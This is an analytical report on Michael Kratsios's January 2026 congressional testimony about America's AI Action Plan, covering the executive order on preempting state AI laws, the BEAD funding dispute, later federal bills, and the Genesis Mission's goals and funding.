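# Michael Kratsios's January 2026 report to Congress on America's AI Action Plan

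## The plan, the witness and the hearing

America's AI Action Plan is the Trump administration's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The White House published it on July 23, 2025, as a set of recommendations to federal agencies. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), testified about the plan's progress to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on January 14, 2026. In his written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) said the administration had "moved from strategy to execution" over the previous six months. He cited specific actions as evidence, and members of both parties then questioned him.

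### Where the plan came from

President Donald Trump called for the plan in an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, on January 23, 2025, in his first week back in office. Such an order can direct how agencies use their existing powers and money, but it cannot change a statute or appropriate new money. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, gave three of Trump's aides 180 days to develop a plan and submit it to him: the assistant for science and technology, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. Kratsios holds the first of those posts alongside his job at OSTP, so in January 2026 he was reporting on a plan he had helped to write.

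Committee staff summarized the plan's history for members in a charter, a pre-hearing briefing paper. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the public submitted more than 10,000 comments and OSTP led the drafting. The drafters sorted their recommendations into three "pillars".

"Accelerate AI Innovation" covers research, regulation and skills. Its recommendations include laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, wider access to scientific data and computing power, and research into how AI systems work and how people can keep control of them. They also include more support for open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and more AI teaching in schools and workplaces.

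"Build American AI Infrastructure" covers permits for data centers, the electricity grid, chip manufacturing, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and training for the workers who will build and run this infrastructure.

In "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security," the drafters paired exports of American AI with stricter enforcement of export controls on semiconductors and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. They also wanted the government to test frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, for risks such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

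Trump issued three executive orders on the day of the plan's release:

- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tells agencies to buy only those large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" creates the American AI Exports Program, which promotes American chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications abroad.
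- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" eases federal rules for data centers and the power supply they need, and offers financial support to large projects.

Unlike those orders, the plan does not bind the agencies. An agency has to take up each recommendation, and some need money or legal authority that only Congress can give.

Counts of the plan's actions vary. White House officials cited more than 90 when they announced it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research with AI, refers to "nearly a hundred", and a later outside audit found 103. The counts probably differ because the plan's recommendations are unnumbered bullet points, some of which assign several tasks to several agencies. For example, in one sentence of the plan, the office that manages federal chip subsidies is to drop extraneous policy requirements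 and also review its grants, which a reader could count as one action or two. A percentage of "actions completed" is therefore hard to interpret without the list of actions used to calculate it.

### Kratsios and his office

*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), the text of the hearing that Tech Policy Press published online the next day, describes Kratsios as "an architect" of the administration's AI roadmap. He grew up in South Carolina, studied at Princeton, spent a year as an investment banker and later worked with technology companies in Silicon Valley. In Trump's first term he was the government's chief technology officer and later also the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director on March 25, 2025.

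OSTP is a small White House office that advises the president on science and technology and coordinates policy among the departments. Kratsios told the subcommittee that "we try to be the hub", and gave the example of a drone on a farm. The aviation regulator, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Agriculture all have a stake in that drone, and OSTP can bring them together through the National Science and Technology Council, an interagency body.

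As a coordinating office, OSTP can set milestones and press agencies to meet them, but it does not run the agencies, sign their contracts, or hire and dismiss their staff. The Commerce Department manages the exports program, the Energy Department runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research and education.

Several questions at the hearing fell outside Kratsios's role. Asked to commit to a manufacturing program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and voluntary technical standards, he answered that it was "a program run out of commerce" and offered to talk to the secretary. Asked about a chatbot contract, he said he had no part in procurement decisions at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. Asked about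 dismissals at NIST, he said he was not familiar with the particular cases. These answers fairly describe how the government divides its work, but they also mean that Kratsios could not answer for many parts of the plan he was reporting on.

Some tasks fall to Kratsios directly. OSTP issued the request for information on AI regulation that he cited in his statement, and he and the First Lady chair the White House's AI Education Task Force. In December 2025 Trump also told him and David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, to prepare federal legislation in connection with an order against state AI laws.

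### What the committee wanted

Like most House committees, the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology divides its field among subcommittees, including this one, the Research and Technology Subcommittee. At a hearing, members take testimony in public but do not vote. The witness submits a written statement, gives a spoken version in about five minutes, and then takes questions from members, who have five minutes each and usually alternate between the parties. The time limit makes it easy to leave part of a question unanswered. One member asked several questions about the chatbot contract in a single turn, and Kratsios responded directly to only some of them.

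The House Science Committee's official web page for the session, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), lists Kratsios as the only witness, so any challenge to his account had to come from the members.

The committee wanted his testimony as material for a bill to renew and update the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2021. The law made OSTP the coordinator of federal AI research policy, directed NSF to fund AI research and education, and directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The AI Action Plan later gave many of the same agencies new assignments.

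Staff put five questions in the charter:

- Which of the plan's recommendations matter most within the committee's jurisdiction?
- What could get in the way of carrying them out?
- How can Congress support the plan?
- What further legislation would complement it?
- How is OSTP coordinating the agencies?

The hearing charter did not include questions about which recommendations the agencies had finished or when they would finish the rest. It was more a request for help with drafting laws than a demand for a progress report, so a witness could satisfy it without giving any completion figures.

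Four members opened the session. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the subcommittee, wanted Congress to write into law both a shared computing resource for researchers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit at NIST that tests advanced models. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, is the ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party. She spent most of her opening statement on cuts to NIST and support for manufacturers.

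Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, presented the plan as closely matching the committee's own bipartisan work. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the full committee's ranking member, said she supported the plan's goals but saw a "disconnect between the action plan's goals and reality", citing the order against state laws and the government's purchases of shares in private companies.

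Obernolte and Babin both compared the plan with a December 2024 report from the House's bipartisan AI task force, which Obernolte led with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. According to the charter, many of these agree with the AI Action Plan, including those on more computing power for researchers, AI education in schools, and better ways to evaluate AI models. This overlap shows that parts of the plan had support in both parties before Trump returned to office, but it is not evidence that anyone has carried out the recommendations.

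The official record of the hearing is the House of Representatives' *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), Serial No. 119-24. The transcript that Lima-Strong published is easier to find but contains errors. Its opening summary refers to Kratsios resisting global AI governance at "AIPAC", a pro-Israel lobbying group, but his written statement refers to APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. The transcript also has "Tuscan eval", evidently a mishearing of "testing and eval", and puts one of Kratsios's answers under Obernolte's name. Tech Policy Press itself advises readers to check the official audio before quoting.

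### The actions Kratsios cited

The written statement runs to about two pages. Under the three pillars, Kratsios listed the following.

Innovation:

- OSTP's request for information on regulatory reform, from late September 2025. A request for information is a public notice in which an agency asks for comments before it decides anything.
- The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025 to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI. Kratsios called it "the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo Program".

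Infrastructure:

- Efforts to "clear away red tape" and make it easier to build AI facilities.
- New energy capacity, which he credited to American industry.
- Support from Trump and the Energy Department for nuclear power, including room for experiments, small modular reactors and continued work on fusion.

International partnerships:

- Opposition to global AI governance at the United Nations, the G7, APEC and elsewhere, and defense of American companies against foreign regulation.
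- The American AI Exports Program. A request for proposals to industry was to come "soon", with a formal launch "in the coming months".

Beyond the plan's pillars, Kratsios said that more than 250 companies had signed the First Lady's Pledge to America's Youth and committed hundreds of millions of dollars to AI education. He said that work remained on training small businesses and workers.

Under questioning, Kratsios cited several things that were not in his written statement, including nearly $100 million in Labor Department awards for AI skills training, a change in federal policy on power plants that serve a data center directly, and more than 35,000 expressions of interest in a program to recruit technologists into government. The statement also omits the order against state laws, which he discussed only when Obernolte asked. It does not mention NIST or NSF either, although both fall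 within the committee's jurisdiction, and members had to raise them.

Kratsios had testified on the plan once before, to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee on September 10, 2025, seven weeks after the plan came out. Both items under innovation in his January statement date from after that hearing, as does the December order on state laws. Trump had created the exports program earlier, on the day the plan came out, but in January the request for proposals was still to come.

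### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

Some of these programs now have other names because of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

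The order changed only the label, defining Super Intelligence as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a still hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, but the official term does not imply that such a system exists. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and Kratsios had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

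The Center for AI Standards and Innovation changed its abbreviation from CAISI to CAISSI, and the American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) has the new title and an edit date of September 30, the day after the order. Other departments have been less thorough, and in December Giella found both terms side by side on State Department and Energy Department pages. Statutes such as the National AI Initiative Act keep their names unless Congress amends them. Lieu, who had led the House task force with Obernolte, said Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence in general.

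## Removing rules on AI and overriding state laws

The only regulatory action in Kratsios's written statement is OSTP's request for information about federal rules. By the time of the hearing, the administration had also begun a campaign against state AI laws under an executive order Trump signed a month earlier. Members asked repeatedly about that order but never about the request.

### The request for information

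Under the AI Action Plan, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and then work with agencies "to take appropriate action". OSTP asked for this information on September 26, 2025, in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and took comments until October 27.

According to the notice, most federal rules predate modern AI and assume that a person is in charge. Medical device rules, for example, suit products that change occasionally, but some diagnostic software updates continuously. Vehicle safety standards assume a human driver. OSTP sorted the resulting barriers into five kinds:

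- Regulatory mismatch: a requirement does not fit AI, but the agency could still achieve its purpose by applying it flexibly, for instance through a waiver or a pilot program.
- Structural incompatibility: the law itself assumes a human actor, so Congress may have to change it or an agency may have to rewrite its regulation.
- Lack of clarity: a rule plausibly covers AI, but the agency has not explained how.
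- Direct hindrance: a rule targets AI itself, such as guidance that keeps federal employees from using AI on their work computers.
- Organizational factors: for example, agency staff do not know that they could grant a waiver.

OSTP asked the public six questions. It wanted people to name specific rules, with legal citations, and the uses of AI each one blocks. It also asked which waivers and exemptions agencies underuse, and what changes or guidance would help. OSTP's tone was milder than the administration's talk of red tape. It wrote that complete deregulation would not deliver AI's benefits, and that suitable rules help the public trust the technology.

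Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, replied that outdated rules could delay AI tools that would make government more efficient. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group, argued that existing laws already deal with most harms from AI because they apply regardless of the technology a company uses. It added that fragmented or overly detailed rules burden small firms most, because they cannot easily afford the fixed cost of legal review. Kratsios later made much the same argument against state laws.

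Kratsios testified 11 weeks after the comment period closed. He told the subcommittee that OSTP was working with industry and the public to relieve innovators of undue burdens, but he did not name a federal rule that any agency had changed as a result. In his December order, Trump credited the administration with "updating existing Federal regulatory frameworks", also without an example. Later rule changes would be hard to trace to the request for comments, because OSTP had said it would not reply to individual submissions or treat any of them as a commitment.

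### Two defeats in Congress, then an order

The White House first tried to stop state AI laws through Congress, urging lawmakers in 2025 to include a ban in that summer's budget bill. One Senate version tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service. In a memo titled *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that the bill offered $500 million in new money to states that gave up regulating AI for ten years. She warned that the government could also take back money it had already promised and reissue it with the same condition. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, read the condition more narrowly.

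The Senate rejected the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1, as Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reminded Kratsios at the hearing. Supporters tried again in December with the annual defense bill. McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, reported that Congress removed the language both times amid bipartisan opposition. The Senate vote shows that this version had little support, but senators who opposed a ten-year ban could still favor a federal law that replaced state rules with national ones.

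Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns these tasks:

| Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that the task force should consider challenging | March 11, 2026 |
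| Commerce Department | Make states with laws on that list ineligible for some leftover BEAD money, as far as federal law allows | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI outputs | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Start considering a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce's list |
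| All agencies | Assess whether they can deny discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them | None |
| Kratsios and Sacks | Draft a federal law that overrides conflicting state AI laws | None |

State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen pointed out in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

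The Justice Department created its task force in a January 9 memo, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, five days before Kratsios testified. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, identified two main arguments the order suggests for the task force's lawsuits. One relies on the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. The other is that existing federal regulations already override the state law. The second argument fits poorly with the administration's wider policy of reducing federal rules on AI, because a state law can conflict only with a federal rule that exists.

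The draft law from Kratsios and Sacks must leave three areas to the states: child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The order also allows exemptions for "other topics". Kratsios cited the three exemptions to both Obernolte and Beyer as a sign of restraint. But the order applies them only to the draft law, so they do not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list.

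### The case for one national standard

Obernolte, who supports preemption (federal law overriding state law), told Kratsios that there should be "a federal lane" and "a state lane". Congress would first define which matters belong to interstate commerce and are therefore for the federal government alone. States would be free to experiment with the rest. He took the December order as an acknowledgment that the president could not do this without Congress, and asked where the boundary should be.

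Kratsios responded with the reasons for a national standard and the three exemptions, but he did not say where federal authority would end and state authority would begin. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* noted that he also gave no date for the recommendations. Because companies sell most AI products across state lines, Congress's definition of interstate commerce could leave states with broad power to regulate AI or almost none.

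Kratsios's main argument in Lima-Strong's transcript is that "deep-pocketed" technology companies cope best with a patchwork of state laws, while start-ups struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, disagreed about who would benefit, calling the administration's policy "another handout to billionaire tech bros".

The economics behind Kratsios's argument are plausible. Legal advice on a new statute costs a company of ten people about as much as it costs a company of 10,000, so it takes a larger share of the small company's budget. But each company's total cost depends on how many laws apply to it. Beyer gave four examples: Colorado's law on discrimination by AI in hiring, California's on transparency about models, New York's on telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and Florida's on apps that create sexualized images. A start-up that sells hiring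 software would have to study the Colorado law, but perhaps none of the others. Start-ups do not have to comply with a state law that covers only the largest developers.

The argument is also no reason for the national standard to be "minimally burdensome", as the order requires, because a strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well. Kratsios gave a different argument for lighter regulation when David Rouzer, a North Carolina Republican, asked about the main obstacles to innovation. The lack of preemption was "certainly up there", he said, but he also wanted each sector's existing regulator to handle AI in its own field. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration would continue to oversee medical diagnostics, and the Federal Aviation Administration drones. He considered a single set of rules for all AI a mistake, and gave the European Union's AI Act as an example.

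This approach benefits from regulators' knowledge of their industries, but it works less well for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which people use for everything from homework to medical questions. New York's disclosure rule and a California law requiring developers to file information on catastrophic risks both apply to these systems. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked how policymakers should prepare for AI that improves itself. Kratsios favored federal research and said that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. If Congress followed this advice and also overrode state laws on such risks, neither level of government would regulate them.

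Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, asked about states that want to help the industry. Utah has a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules, and Kratsios said he would like more states to do this. But the sandbox also makes Utah's rules differ from those of other states, and a company that relies on it still has to check the rules elsewhere. Kratsios's support for it suggests that he objected mainly to states adding restrictions, and less to state laws varying.

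### Who decides which laws are onerous

Lofgren called the order unconstitutional in her opening statement. In her view, it lets the administration decide which state laws are too burdensome and redirect billions of dollars on that basis, when those choices belong to Congress and the state legislatures. She said California's governor had been right to veto some bills that went too far, but she objected to overriding the states "while here in Congress, we do nothing". She also cited Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had said an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, and 36 state attorneys general from both parties, who had written to congressional leaders against hasty preemption.

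Kratsios did not address the constitutional question. Lofgren's objection is stronger against the funding provisions than against the lawsuits. The Justice Department can already challenge state laws in court, where a judge decides. But the Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending, and Congress had recently refused to attach an AI condition to broadband money. Trump's order limits funding cutoffs to those federal law permits, so a court could block one without striking down the whole order.

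Lofgren and Obernolte agreed that Congress should legislate but disagreed about what should happen until it does. Lofgren wanted states to keep protecting their residents, whereas Trump's order tells agencies to act immediately against the most "onerous" state laws.

Beyer asked which part of the Constitution lets the OSTP director overrule state legislatures. Kratsios said the decision was not his and that the Commerce secretary would make the list "in consultation with me". Asked whether he would have a say in the criteria, he called it "a process to be determined" and repeated that Commerce was responsible.

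The order supports Kratsios on who makes the list, and Beyer had overstated Kratsios's power. But Kratsios has a larger role than his answers suggested. The order has Commerce consult him on the list and the Justice Department's task force consult him on which laws to challenge, and it makes him joint author of the draft law. It also leaves "onerous" largely undefined. At a minimum, Commerce must list laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. Eight weeks before the deadline, Kratsios could not tell Beyer what other criteria would apply.

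Rivas ended her time by condemning the threat to broadband funds. She compared it with the ban that Congress had removed from the budget bill, and said the administration was using federal money as a weapon against perceived enemies. She asked no question about it, so Kratsios did not respond. The order's broadband provision is narrower than the Senate version that Cantwell had described. It applies only to "non-deployment" funds, the BEAD money left over after states have paid for building networks, but these still total about $21 billion, or half the program. The order's provision on discretionary grants could affect many other programs.

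### "Truthful outputs"

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, questioned the order's instruction to list laws that make AI models alter their truthful outputs. She asked what a truthful output is, what legal basis the administration has for determining the truth, and whether the phrase covers only generative AI or also other systems, such as those that detect breast cancer.

Kratsios referred Foushee each time to a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, and added that he did not work on procurement guidance. That memo is guidance for agencies on following the "Preventing Woke AI" order when they buy AI models. But she had asked about the test that Commerce would apply to state laws in consultation with Kratsios. The memo may have a definition for federal purchasing, but the order does not apply that definition to the states.

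The order does not define the phrase either. It only gives an example, a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that, according to the order, may force models to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. The FTC's assignment extends this reasoning. If a state law makes a model give a false answer, a company that obeys the law deceives its customers. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, so the state law would conflict with federal law and be overridden.

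This all depends on the model's original answer being true, which is hard to establish for many AI systems. Suppose a hiring tool gives low scores to applicants over 50 because the employer has rarely hired people of that age. The scores may accurately reflect the employer's past choices, but they do not show who would do the job best. If a state requires the developer to correct for age, the correction may remove an error. In Foushee's breast cancer example, by contrast, doctors can check the system's answer with a biopsy. Her question about which systems the order covers was therefore substantive.

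### What happened to the broadband money

Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the BEAD program, was due to issue guidance on the program's leftover money by March 11, 2026, including which states were ineligible. Five days before the deadline, NTIA head Arielle Roth said the agency needed more time to review a large volume of comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On June 30 she promised a House subcommittee the guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

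NTIA's September 3 notice covered only one use of the money, a new round of bidding to connect homes and businesses that the program had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that the agency still had to say which states would lose access to the money because of their AI laws. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that NTIA said the next day it would not issue further guidance right away.

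By the end of September, six senators (three Democrats, two Republicans and an independent) were pressing the Commerce Department to release it, Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. More than six months after the deadline, the administration had not used this guidance to cut off any state's share. But the delay had left every state, including those with no AI laws that the administration disliked, waiting to learn how it could use the rest of the money.

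California, which has passed some of the laws at issue, accepted its BEAD grant in November. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state objected to federal conditions, but the dispute was over its net neutrality rules and its rules on which phone companies must serve everyone in their area.

### Federal legislation since January

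The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The framework asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. It also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, in line with Kratsios's preference for using existing agencies. States would keep general laws such as those against fraud, along with their powers over child protection, the location of data centers and their own use of AI. This gave Obernolte a fuller answer about the boundary between federal and state powers than he had received in January, but Congress still had to write and pass a bill.

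Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would override state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That wording appears to leave states more room to regulate how businesses use AI, for example in hiring.

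Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, also requires audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Because companies would take on federal duties in exchange for relief from state laws, the draft partly meets Lofgren's objection to overriding states while Congress does nothing. Its three-year limit is also much shorter than the ten years in the Senate's failed ban. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours.

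Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state AI laws but also require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Such a law would give Kratsios the single national standard he had argued for, but probably not a "minimally burdensome" one.

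These drafts competed with many other bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in September. As of December 2026, no federal law had replaced the states' AI rules. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the change, though the new Congress could pass a federal standard. Trump can veto any bill it sends him, so a preemption law will probably need terms that both he and the Democratic majority accept.

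## The Genesis Mission to use AI in science

Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, four months after the AI Action Plan came out. The plan had not recommended it, and Kratsios called it "the main thing that is new to the agenda" since the plan. The two overlap, however, and Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, linked the order to the plan's promise to create the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI.

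### What the order requires

The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the Energy Department responsible for building the American Science and Security Platform. This is a shared system that brings together:

- computing power, from the national laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services
- data, including federal collections, open datasets, companies' proprietary data and synthetic data that the department's computers generate
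- foundation models, which are large AI models trained on a whole field of science and adaptable to many tasks within it
- AI agents, programs that can work through many steps on their own, such as comparing designs and evaluating results
- robotic laboratories that can run experiments under AI direction

The mission aims to connect these parts in a loop. A model trained on past results predicts which experiment is most worth trying. Robots or automated instruments run it, and software adds the measurements to the model's data before the model picks the next experiment. Scientists set the goal and check the results.

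One funded project would apply this to particle accelerators. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that will build a shared AI platform to run and design accelerators autonomously. Operators have to tune the magnets that steer an accelerator's beam. An AI system could choose magnet settings, measure the beam, compare it with the prediction and choose again.

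Accelerators suit this method because sensors show the effect of a new setting almost at once. Enzyme design, the subject of another award, is harder to speed up. AI can propose new enzymes quickly, but a laboratory still has to make and test each one.

The order gives the Energy Department these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges for the mission |
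| February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| July 22, 2026 | Review which federal laboratories can run AI-directed experiments |
| August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge, if funds allow |
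| November 24, 2026, then yearly | Report on the platform, its users, its partnerships and its scientific results |

Kratsios testified nine days before the first deadline, so members had no missed or completed milestone to ask him about.

Kratsios has a larger formal role in the Genesis Mission than in most of the programs he described. The order gives him "general leadership" of the mission. He adds other agencies' challenges to the Energy Department's list, helps those agencies contribute data and coordinate their funding, and looks for foreign collaborators. The yearly report goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget director, and the order does not require anyone to send it to Congress.

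### Doubling research output in a decade

Kratsios told the subcommittee that the overall goal was to double the output of American research and development in a decade. That would require growth of about 7.2% a year, compounded.

The order contains no such target, and officials have worded it in different ways. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that the Energy Department spoke at the launch of doubling the "productivity and impact" of American research. Output and productivity are different goals, because a country can raise its research output by spending more, whereas higher productivity means getting more from each dollar or scientist. If research spending grew by 3% a year, productivity would have to grow by only about 4% a year for output to double in about ten years.

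Kratsios did not say how anyone would measure output, and the obvious measures all have problems. Scientists could publish twice as many papers without making twice as many discoveries, especially if AI helps them write. New drugs matter more to the public, but a drug discovered near the end of the decade would probably not reach patients until the next decade. The order requires the yearly reports to cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but sets no baseline for them.

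The goal also covers far more research than the government controls. Kratsios told members that the country spends about $1 trillion a year on R&D and that the private sector pays for and conducts roughly 70% of it. If output is proportional to spending and private research stays the same, the remaining 30% would have to more than quadruple its output for the national total to double. But companies are adopting AI too, so national output could double without Genesis causing much of the increase.

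This is one reason Kratsios emphasized industry partners so heavily. He said, correctly, that more than 20 had joined; the department had announced 24 companies in December. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a critique from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia among them. The companies had signed memorandums of understanding, which usually state an intention to cooperate without committing either side to a particular amount of money or work.

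### The comparison with Apollo

Kratsios's claim that Genesis was the largest federal scientific effort since Apollo is hard to support on cost. NASA spent about $25 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973 (roughly $250 billion in today's money). At the time of the hearing, the administration had not given a cost for Genesis. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, declined to give an expected cost in an interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). IFP noted that the 2025 budget law had provided $150 million for AI in civilian science and $115 million for the department's nuclear weapons agency.

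A larger figure came in July, with the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Even that is only about 2% of Apollo's cost. Some of it was also uncertain. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, listed these federal contributions:

- over $250 million from the Energy Department for research awards
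- over $200 million from the Pentagon in fiscal year 2026, and over $1.3 billion in 2027
- over $100 million from NASA over the next few years, by its administrator's estimate

These add up to less than $2 billion, so most of the $5 billion must come from other agencies or programs. The largest item was for a fiscal year that had not begun, and Congress had not yet passed the spending bills for it.

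Companies and other partners pledged over $800 million more, but not necessarily in cash. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. The value of such credits and tokens depends on whether scientists use them, and providing them may cost a company less than their stated price.

Genesis looks bigger if the comparison includes the government's existing laboratories, supercomputers and data, most of which the government had paid for before Trump signed the order. In new funding, Genesis is also far smaller than some programs since Apollo, such as the International Space Station.

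### What members asked

Only Republicans asked about Genesis. Babin asked what specific outcomes to expect in the next two to three years. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios said he wanted to bring in data from other agencies, such as health data and data from NSF, and to find foreign partners with something to offer. These steps would help build the program but are not scientific results. When Babin asked about the vision beyond the first decade, Kratsios repeated the goal of doubling output within that decade.

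Kennedy was sponsoring the Genesis Act, a bill to write Trump's executive order into law. A later president could cancel the order without Congress, but repealing a statute would take another act of Congress. A law that only copied the order would not fund the mission, because Congress provides money through separate spending bills. Kennedy asked how OSTP would work with the Energy Department and other agencies. Kratsios did not comment on the bill, but said that bringing those agencies in was his main priority for the next six months and that technology ministers from other countries wanted to take part.

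Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and gave Kratsios the rest of his time to say what he needed from Congress. Kratsios talked about Genesis. He said research that once took years could take months, weeks or even days, and asked Congress for "the right funding mechanisms" and for policies that would let agencies share data. He did not name a sum or any law that was an obstacle.

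Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who also sits on the House subcommittee that writes the Energy Department's budget, asked which programs Congress should protect in future years. He said the House had just passed a bill with $8.4 billion for the department's Office of Science. Kratsios named demonstrations of small nuclear reactors and full funding for Genesis, which he called the administration's "legacy-defining scientific endeavor", but again gave no amount. The $8.4 billion would fund all of the Office of Science's work, from biofuels research to particle physics, so it is not a figure for Genesis.

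### Money from Congress

The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* implies that the Office of Science's final 2026 budget was $8.24 billion, slightly less than Franklin's figure. For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $7.14 billion, a 13% cut, while describing AI and Genesis as a primary focus of the office's work.

It also requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. The increase for the new office would be about the same size as the cut to the old one. IFP reported that the House had signaled it would not provide the extra money, while the Senate was still considering it. In May, House appropriators passed the 2027 bill that funds the Energy Department (Kuo, 2026, *House Appropriators Pass the Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Energy and Water Appropriations*). Chuck Fleischmann,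 who chairs the subcommittee responsible for the bill, called the Office of Science one of his high priorities. In late July, AIP reported that Congress had made little public progress on the 2027 spending bills over the previous few weeks.

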